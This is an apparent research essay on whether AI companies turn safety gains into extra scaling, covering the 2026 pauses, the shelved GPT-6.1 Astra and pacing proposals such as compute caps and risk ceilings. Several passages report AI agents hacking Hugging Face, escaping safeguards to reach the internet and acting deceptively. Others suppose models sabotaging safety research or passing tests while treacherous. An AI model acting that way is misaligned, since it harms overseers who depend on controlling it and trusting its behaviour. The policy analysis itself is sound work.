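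It was hard to tell when this happened. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had been 1.97 times the baseline, just short of the doubling. Zinner writes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Cotra (2026) concluded on November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had also revised the definition in April and July.

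Anthropic had promised to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Its current policy instead calls for better security, logging, alignment tests and reports. These measures may well reduce risk, but Anthropic can keep scaling while it works on them.

### From a restricted model to a public one

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

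Two months later the public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If the safeguards catch the dangerous requests, attackers get only the weaker model's help while everyone else gets the stronger one, and the developer keeps most of the safety gain on those requests. Attackers who can disguise their requests still get the stronger model's full capability.

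How much of the gain was lost depends on what Anthropic would have done in June without these safeguards. If it would have kept the model restricted for longer, the safeguards led to much wider use, and any extra risk from that use counts as compensation. If competition would have led it to release the model anyway, the safeguards only made that release safer, and none of the gain was lost. The first possibility seems more likely, at least for the next few months, because Anthropic had just shown that it was willing to hold a model back.

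Total risk could have risen or fallen. More people could use a powerful model after June than before, which probably raised the chance of misuse. But the organisations with early access had two months to repair their software, and those repairs also protect against other companies' models. If the trend in Epoch's review continued, some of those models would have reached a similar hacking ability within about seven months, so the restriction was most useful as a head start for defenders.

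### Pauses after agents broke the rules

Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped parts of their work after their agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It wanted time to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a model from outside systems.

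By September most of this training had resumed under the new safeguards. Some high-risk environments stayed closed because they still needed a manual review or better monitoring. This is strong evidence that the safeguards affected how much training Anthropic did, because environments with adequate monitoring reopened while others at the same company stayed closed over the same period.

The closed environments are a poor comparison group for calculating the offset. Anthropic presumably closed the most dangerous ones for longest, so the two groups differed in more than their monitoring. Training that resumed after a pause also isn't necessarily extra training. If Anthropic only returned to what it was doing in June, with better monitoring than before, the risk from that training fell. Adding riskier environments because the monitoring was good would have offset some of that reduction.

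Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. According to Axios, each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. This applies a conditional scaling commitment to staff. It gives the engineers a good reason to finish the security work, but it also means that they move back from safety to products once they succeed.

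OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When a pause has a fixed length, faster safety progress leads to better safeguards by the time training resumes, whereas if the pause ends once safeguards are ready, faster progress lets training resume sooner. A fixed pause therefore preserves more of an unexpected safety gain, but it can end before the company has solved the problem.

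Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Ad hoc pauses are also hard to study, because without a rule known in advance, researchers can't easily tell what would have happened otherwise.

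### A release that OpenAI shelved

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

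OpenAI's release plan gives an unusually good indication of what would have happened otherwise. If the alignment results had been good enough, the public would probably have had GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The shortfall kept a poorly aligned model from ordinary users, which lowered the risk from public use compared with the original plan.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If better alignment made that release possible, OpenAI turned a safety gain into wider use of a powerful model. That could leave everyone safer than the October release would have, since the later model presumably met the standard the earlier one had failed, but still at greater risk than if OpenAI had released neither. The shelved model may also have remained available inside OpenAI, where a model that exceeds its authority could do considerable damage.

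### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model from November to at least January because of a similar shortfall. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The release pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve.

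Anthropic probably delayed by choice, since the text of its policy doesn't seem to have required a delay. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic had strong evidence of adequate safeguards at every competitor.

Anthropic's restraint was also hard to predict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had read the company's October prospectus as indicating that it would not pace the frontier on its own. A month later it was doing so, at least for six weeks. Anyone using the prospectus or the formal policy to predict what Anthropic would do without better safeguards would have expected too little restraint.

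A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the announced pause might just be part of the usual training cycle, since Anthropic could have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to the later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that a false public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. That makes a lie less likely, but a company that does delay a run can still use its chips for other capability research.

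Smaller-scale research continued, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at only a few days. The pause in general releases has a similar limitation, since employees can still use new models to develop the next ones even though most outside users can't access them.

If the security and alignment work succeeds, Anthropic will train the more capable model that it held back. Until then, total risk is lower than if training had started in November. Whether it stays lower depends on how much the new safeguards reduce the new model's risk, which nobody could know in December. If the work fails, Amodei's announcement allows a longer delay, since it says "at least", but doesn't guarantee one.

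Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Lotz describes this as an experiment. Unlike the pretraining delay, this wait is fixed, so better safeguards don't shorten it.

Together, these cases weaken the objection that no developer is holding back, an objection Trammell largely accepted in 2024. By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training or releases because their safeguards weren't good enough. Both acknowledged that the delays hurt them competitively.

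### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised.

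None of these measures limits a company's speed or ties its permission to scale to its safety record. An audit could still lead to more scaling if it reassured customers, investors or the company's own leaders, but auditors with enough access could collect the data needed to find out whether this happens. In early December the first deadlines had not passed, so there were no results to judge.

### Why the offset is so hard to measure

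The cases of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that safeguards affect what companies train and release, but they don't show how much of the safety gain was offset by extra scaling. To calculate that, a researcher would need to know the hazard without the safety gain, the hazard with the gain but no extra scaling, and the hazard that actually resulted. Only the last of these occurred, and even that is hard to estimate.

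Suppose a company starts with capability 1 and safety 1, and a hazard of 1% a month. A year later its safety has doubled, its capability is 2.4 and its hazard, using the same formula as before, is 1.2%. The offset depends on how much its capability would have grown without the safety gain:

| Capability without the safety gain | Hazard without the gain | Hazard with the gain and no extra scaling | Actual hazard | Offset |
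|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.4 |
| 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0 |

In the first row, the safety gain caused all the extra scaling and so increased the risk. In the last row, the company would have scaled just as far anyway, so the safety work halved what the risk would have been. The hazard rises from 1% to 1.2% in every row, so someone who only compared it before and after might wrongly conclude that the safety work had increased the risk each time.

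Capability has been growing quickly for other reasons. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on an estimate from METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If AI also speeds up safety research, capability and safety will rise together even when neither causes the other.

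Cohen and Einav could compare states with and without seat belt laws. A similar comparison is harder for AI companies because there are only a few leading ones and they copy one another. Some adopted biological weapons classifiers similar to Anthropic's, so a company without its own safeguard programme may still have benefited from another's. The companies also compete, so one company's release can change when another releases its model.

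Lags add to the problem, and Anthropic's milestones show how easy it is to tell a convincing story from a few dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a goal for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of outsiders rewarded for finding jailbreaks. About five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and three weeks after that it announced the pause in general releases.

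The milestone may have given Anthropic the confidence to release the new model. A better way of finding jailbreaks may also have exposed weaknesses in the filters and led to the pause. Both could be true, or the dates could be a coincidence.

### What data would help

The most useful record would be a company's plans, written before it knows the results of its safety tests. If the plans said when it intended to train and release each model, and what it would do if the safeguards failed, researchers could compare them with what happened. OpenAI's planned October release is valuable evidence for this reason. Researchers might get a reliable estimate from dozens of such cases, including routine releases that never made the news, but not from one.

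Companies could also test their new safeguards on their old models. Suppose that attackers succeed in 10% of attempts against the old model with the old safeguards, 4% against the old model with the new safeguards, and 7% against the new model with the new safeguards. The new safeguards cut the success rate by six percentage points, and the change of model raised it by three, apparently offsetting half the gain. This comparison would still treat all the added capability as a response to the safety gain, so it has to be used with the record of plans. It would also measure only the success rate, although a successful attack on a stronger model can do more damage.

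Monthly figures on how companies divide their computing power would help distinguish the possible explanations. If a company moved computing power from safety to capability research after outsiders published a useful method, that would suggest crowding out. If it kept up its safety work but started larger training runs as soon as a safeguard passed its tests, risk compensation would be more likely. The figures would also show whether Anthropic's pretraining delay reduced its capability research or only changed which kind of research used the chips.

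Researchers would also need risk estimates that are comparable from one model to the next. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, including changes in its safeguards and the decisions it made between reports. If each report concluded only that risk was "low", the risk could rise tenfold without readers noticing. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report rests on eight main claims. If the company kept the same claims in every report and put a probability on each, readers could see whether the risk was rising.

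Some of this data could help competitors or attackers, so embedded evaluators or the Accord's auditors could collect it from several companies, using the same definitions, and publish only the combined estimates. They would need to start before the next safety gains, because once a company knows how things turned out, it can't reconstruct an honest record of what it would have done.

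## Whether scaling should depend on demonstrated safety or be limited regardless

Researchers may need years to measure the offset, but people are drafting laws for AI companies now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given capability. Its supporters disagree about what should end the delay. A developer with better safeguards can speed up if permission depends on demonstrated safety, but has to wait if the limit applies regardless. In the second case, society keeps the safety gain as lower risk and goes without the extra capability.

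### The case for conditional permission

An unconditional limit restrains careful and careless developers alike. The two developers compared earlier each had capability 1, with monthly hazards of 0.25% and 1%. A law that halves the capability of both cuts their total monthly hazard from 1.25% to 0.625%. The regulator could reach the same total by leaving the careful developer alone and reducing the careless one's capability to 0.375. Customers would then have 1.375 units of capability instead of 1.

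The careless developer could also regain room to scale by improving its safeguards, which the blanket law would give it no reason to do. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on assessed risk would even give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If the limit were a cap on computing power instead, a company that switched to such an algorithm would make less progress with its allowance.

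Conditional rules may also be easier to agree on. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued this in 2024 about what he called if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model gains a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. People who think the danger is two years away and people who think it is fifty years away can both sign, because the second group expects no restrictions for decades. A halt would require the second group to accept restrictions now because of a danger they consider distant.

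Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar distinction. He considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they aren't. He also warns that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets each side argue about a policy the other doesn't want.

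It is easy to overestimate how much more willing companies are to promise a conditional pause than an unconditional one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, denies that they are more willing, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. He is referring to evidence about how rivals will behave, but safety tests can be just as ambiguous. One of Anthropic's reasons for giving up its promise to pause was that tests couldn't show definitively whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two parties who sign the same if-then commitment may find out only later that they disagree about whether its condition has been met.

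Capable systems may also help make their successors safe. The AI Futures Project wants AI to advance when the safety evidence is strong, partly because this gives people more time with capable models that can work on safety research and better institutions. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, applies this to a world with no global pause. Safety-minded companies would develop AI to just short of superintelligence, then pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed. They would use that AI to help with alignment research during the pause, and release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before the rivals could release their own. He calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one.

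Capable models could help with safety research, but a model good enough to do that research may also be good enough to sabotage it. A developer has to trust the model before the research that would justify that trust is finished. The potential help is a good argument for using safe, capable models on safety research, but a weaker one for building a model whose safety nobody has established yet.

### More capability at the same risk

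People often want safer technology so that they can do more with it. Doubling capability while the hazard stays the same is a net gain if the benefits are real and the people exposed to the risk share them. So an offset of 1, where further scaling cancels the whole safety gain, isn't necessarily a failure, though keeping that safety gain might have been even better.

Suppose each unit of capability is worth 1 a month to an insider, and a catastrophe would cost this person 100. An outsider faces the same loss but gets only a fifth of the benefit. Their expected net benefits per month are:

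| Situation | Capability | Hazard per month | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety gain | 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Whole gain kept as lower risk | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Scaling back to the old risk | 2 | 1% | 1 | −0.6 |
| Scaling past the old risk | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5 | −0.9 |

Both people are better off at capability 2 than before the safety gain, but the outsider would be even better off if the developer had stayed at capability 1. At capability 3, the insider is better off than in any of those cases, but the outsider is worse off than if nobody had improved safety.

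When capability scales from 1 to 2, the insider gains 0.5 and the outsider loses 0.3, so the insider could pay the outsider 0.3 and still be better off. With two outsiders for every insider, together the outsiders lose 0.6, which is more than the insider gains, so no payment can make everyone better off. Outsiders must also actually receive the payment. Suing afterwards is no use to people who have died and little use against a bankrupt company, so outsiders would need their share in advance, perhaps through taxes or cheap access to the technology.

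The old level of risk may also have been too high for everyone. If the insider's loss from a catastrophe were 300 instead of 100, the insider's net benefit would be −2 before the safety gain, −0.5 if the developer keeps the gain and −1 if it scales back to the old risk, so the insider would prefer a cap too. In all these examples, scaling is worthwhile for someone only if the benefit they get from a unit of capability outweighs the harm they expect from the half-point of monthly hazard it still carries. Keeping total risk no higher than last year's isn't enough to justify scaling, because perhaps nobody had a good reason to accept last year's risk.

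### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI development, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for how the United States could do it. The group would start with the simplest proposals and move toward ones that work better but are harder to carry out.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none to train new ones. Companies could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run their models, so the AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap.

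A more lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research labelled as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. If companies had to publish too much, however, they might keep their newest models and methods out of the safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule seemed to produce safety research without much capability research. In its modelling, the project assumes that the safety share would still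 produce some capability progress, as much as another 5% of computing power would produce.

Gan found that safety research can lower the risk without delaying capability if its computing power is taken from customers. This also holds when the danger is smaller to begin with, in which case the chance of a catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research does less than one percentage point better for the same limit on lost customer services. This counts against a proposal that reserves 70% of computing power for customers. But Gan's result depends on how much service customers are willing to lose, and the AI Futures Project also has other reasons for wanting slower progress, such as giving society time to react.

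Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would help people outside the company notice what was coming.

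The delay has more effect when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 59% of the newest model's capability. If capability doubles every three months, it has about 12%. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule while expecting to give up little. Karnofsky's if-then commitments are attractive for the same reason, but this rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

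### The 1% threshold

The AI Futures Project's last option is a maximum level of risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk each company poses over a coming period, and the regulator would average their estimates. The company would have to keep that average below a limit, for example 1% a month.

The forecasters chose 1% by asking what the United States could achieve alone. In their worked example, which Gan's model also uses, an 18-month full-speed period carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that a good regime could cut the chance to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% a month for each. They expect the risk to rise over time, so the maximum for any one month would be higher.

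The total risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each carry a 1% risk per month, the combined risk over 18 months is 42%, close to the target. If the regime also adds a year of delay, the combined risk rises to the 60% calculated earlier for 30 months. To keep it at 40% over the longer period, each company's risk would have to average about 0.57% per month.

The AI Futures Project calls a threshold of 1% risk a month "enormously high". The FAA allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% threshold is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. Still, the AI Futures Project thinks keeping the risk down to even 1% a month might be very hard while AI is changing so fast.

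One problem is that the accepted level of risk may be too high. A company held to 1% may turn each safety gain into capability until it is back at 1%, a level nobody has argued is good for the people exposed to it. The AI Futures Project would also make the threshold depend partly on foreign competition, tightening it if China regulated in a similar way and relaxing it if China sped up.

### Why safety cases could work best

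Despite these problems, the AI Futures Project thought in August that pacing by safety cases would be ideal if done well. One reason is that a company held to a constant share of computing power for capability research gains most of its extra time while its models are still fairly weak. The forecasters would rather gain that time later, when moving too fast is most dangerous and the models are good enough to help with alignment and governance.

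Another reason is that there is often a better response to a problem than slowing down. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. The company should take that model out of use and wait until it has good protections. A limit on computing power doesn't require this, but an assessor judging the company's whole operation could. Assessors could also credit a company for having models whose reasoning humans can read, for monitoring its agents closely, and for giving someone the authority to shut down a risky internal model.

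The August proposal also lists what could go wrong. The assessors have to be accurate, and companies will press them to find low risk. Monthly assessments may reward quick fixes over long-term alignment research. A hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas cheating on a computing limit would be easier to catch. A badly run system could also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

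### Why blunter limits may be better for now

By November, Westover (2026), one of the group's researchers, had concluded that safety cases were the wrong place to start. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* considers requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before deploying it, and to halt development until they are convinced.

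Westover first supposes that auditors have a "magic box" that shows exactly whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Even then, he thinks relying on the box alone would be a mistake. Someone could steal a company's algorithms and build a dangerous model that the company had never deployed. Waiting until the danger is close is also risky because stopping may take longer than expected, as it might for a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff.

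Making scaling depend on demonstrated safety could also make other countries and companies less likely to cooperate. They can see a company slow down today, but they have to trust its promise to stop later. If it does stop, it may do so suddenly, leaving too little time to negotiate. Companies would also have a reason to avoid releasing models publicly or running tests that might bring out bad behaviour, so the public could know less about what AI can do.

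Most of these objections concern rules that look only at deployment. The August proposal was broader because its assessors would estimate the risk from a company's whole operation and could count weak security against the company. Westover's other main objection, which applies to both approaches, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore make unprincipled judgments under great pressure to let companies continue, and the companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

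If an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its developer, lowering that estimate to 1% requires evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is trustworthy as if it isn't. A clean test result is much weaker evidence than that if a treacherous model would probably have passed too. The auditor then can't rely on the model being safe, even though it may well be.

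In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between the abilities to build AI safely, evaluate its risks, and restrain its development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A regulator that relies on safety cases has to be able to evaluate risk before it can restrain anyone. If it caps computing power instead, it can restrain companies while it improves its evaluations.

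Westover therefore wants a stopgap that starts now. He suggests a six-month lag before companies use new models for AI research, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for that research, or a limit on the computing power devoted to it, perhaps zero or 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026. He would use the time to strengthen security, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban that would last until people know how to build powerful AI safely. The AI Futures Project had already described safety cases in August as the option needing the most preparation, so its view of the ideal may not have changed, but it has become more pessimistic about getting there in time.

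### How a computing cap would work

Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a cap in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. Under the cap, it would use 19% for capability research and 51% for customers, and more than before for safety research and classifiers that detect misuse.

Each company would log what its chips were doing, sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Work that advances both capability and safety would count as capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on their project's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An independent auditor would check the disclosures. Dean and Larsen think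 that with extra measures auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company capped at 15% might really be using 21%.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors need these compute allocation records even to enforce a delay on the internal use of new models, because otherwise a company could use a banned model on unmonitored chips.

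A cap set as a share of computing power also loosens over time. If a company cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of its computing power, and its total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then in a little over a year it will be using as much computing power for that research as before. Westover's limit of 10% of spending at the end of 2026 wouldn't grow like this. Neither limit loosens in response to safety gains, so a company can't earn more capability research by becoming safer.

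However, Larsen and Dean's plan moves a lot of computing power to customers. In their example the customers' share grows 2.7-fold, and wider use could lead to more misuse. Any extra misuse wouldn't be risk compensation, because the wider use results from the cap, not from better safeguards. But it could offset some of the reduction in risk, especially if the greatest dangers come from people misusing current models rather than from companies losing control of future ones.

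### Estimated delays

The AI Futures Project has modelled several limits, but the estimates refer to different milestones:

| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models assist AI research | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
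| Wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |

An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that might follow once AI does most AI research. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate and think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland's figures for the other three are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. He considers it generous to assume that the 60- to 90-day wait would cover every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if companies could keep using slightly better models, each too small a step to trigger a new wait.

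The six-week training delay has so little effect in the model because the company can use the time to find a better recipe for the training run. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay, but only a little. The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, so the researchers building the next one always get it later.

All of these figures come from one group, which favours slowing AI down and expects fast progress without intervention. They are also estimates of time, and a delay lowers risk only to the extent that people use it or would otherwise have been less prepared. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted entirely. If a cap delayed American companies by a year and China didn't slow down too, the delay could use up much of the American lead.

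### Amodei's principles for legislation

At the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law that mix conditional permission with limits that apply regardless of demonstrated safety. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have access to each company much like an employee's. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could also block a public release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power is conditional, because a company with strong enough safeguards could go ahead.

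The fourth principle is a speed limit to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Lifland quotes Amodei's suggestion of a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Because the period restricts only capability work, the new model could do safety research in the meantime. This partly answers the argument that slowing down deprives safety researchers of their best tools. The AI Futures Project would also like an exception for safety research, unless companies could exploit it too easily.

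The fifth principle is that the law should moderate how fast capability advances across the industry. According to Lifland, Amodei finds it more promising to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security than to cap computing power for research. The fifth principle is therefore largely conditional too. If regulators set the required improvements correctly, companies would scale only as fast as their safeguards allowed. If the requirements were too low, companies could offset most of each safety gain, and the waiting period would only delay this by a few months.

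This dispute rests on a disagreement about how much safety anyone can achieve soon. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are badly inadequate. Someone who shares Amodei's view will expect safety cases to become convincing before long and will see the harm of an unconditional cap mainly as lost medicine and economic growth, while someone who shares Lifland's will expect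 companies to be scaling on weak evidence for years.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and leave companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly supports both. Liability gives a company some reason to keep its safety gains after a regulator has approved its model, since approval wouldn't protect it in court. This incentive works better for a large accident than for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than the company is worth.

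Congress may not pass any of this soon. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one policy expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### OpenAI's common limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead that AI companies agree on capability limits and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone could be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The companies would then set another limit and another milestone.

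The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular tasks, with lower values meaning better prediction. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear as log-perplexity, the logarithm of this measure, falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to get worse. In effect, he proposes stopping before a point where capability may jump and the evidence of safety may weaken. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures used to set limits and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures despite the real disadvantage to itself.

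Under this arrangement, safety gains lower society's risk until the industry reaches the milestone. After that, how much of the reduction remains depends on how high the next limit is. If safety has doubled at the milestone, raising the limit to 1.4 times its previous level works like the gain-splitting rule, and doubling it works like a fixed risk ceiling. Companies would all have a reason to reach the milestone, but none could earn a higher limit than its rivals, so the most careful company couldn't use its better safeguards to get ahead.

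The measure can't be compared fairly across companies as it stands. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into different units, called tokens, and that Anthropic uses many more per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second has a log-perplexity per token one-third lower. It would look much closer to the limit without being more capable. Companies could avoid this by measuring prediction per character on the same text, though they would have to agree on the text.

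Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a simple limit on pretraining perplexity would be good but less useful than other ways of pacing. Perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledged, and companies could game it. For example, they could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

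### A speed limit with safety conditions inside it

A regulator could also limit how fast capability may grow and still require evidence of safety for any scaling within that limit. Suppose a timetable lets capability rise from 1 to at most 1.5 over a year, and a separate rule limits monthly hazard to 1%. A developer subject to both can scale only as far as the stricter one allows.

| Safety after a year | Timetable alone | Risk ceiling alone | Both |
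|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability 1.5, hazard 1.5% | Capability 1, hazard 1% | Capability 1, hazard 1% |
| 2 | Capability 1.5, hazard 0.75% | Capability 2, hazard 1% | Capability 1.5, hazard 0.75% |
| 4 | Capability 1.5, hazard 0.38% | Capability 4, hazard 1% | Capability 1.5, hazard 0.38% |

The developer can use safety gains to increase capability until its safety reaches 1.5. Any gains beyond that lower the risk to society. If safety research stalls, the ceiling prevents the developer from scaling to a more dangerous level just because the timetable allows it. A cap on computing power alone wouldn't prevent this.

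The timetable also helps when the regulator misjudges a developer's safety. The overrated developer in the earlier example, with a rating of 4 and a true safety of 2, caused a hazard of 2% under the risk ceiling alone. Adding the timetable stops it at capability 1.5 and lowers the hazard to 0.75%. The timetable helps more when the evidence is worse, so a regulator might start with a slow one and loosen it as risk assessment improves.

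The drawback of this protection is that a developer with a true safety of 4 forgoes 2.5 units of capability that it could have had under the 1% ceiling. Improving its safety beyond 1.5 also earns it no more room to scale. A regulator could still encourage safety work in other ways, such as by offering lower insurance charges or preference for government contracts, or by requiring developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to it. Outsiders who bear the risk without sharing much of the benefit would presumably accept the loss of capability gladly, but patients waiting for a drug that the stronger model might have helped to discover would not.

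Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait limits the pace of scaling less than the timetable does because it governs when a company may use a new model to improve later ones, not how capable the next model can be. A company with much better safeguards could use the wait to prepare a bigger jump in capability. If regulators then approved the new model, the safety gain would have lasted only as long as the delay. The wait would preserve much more of the gain if it were combined with a cap on the computing power used for capability research.

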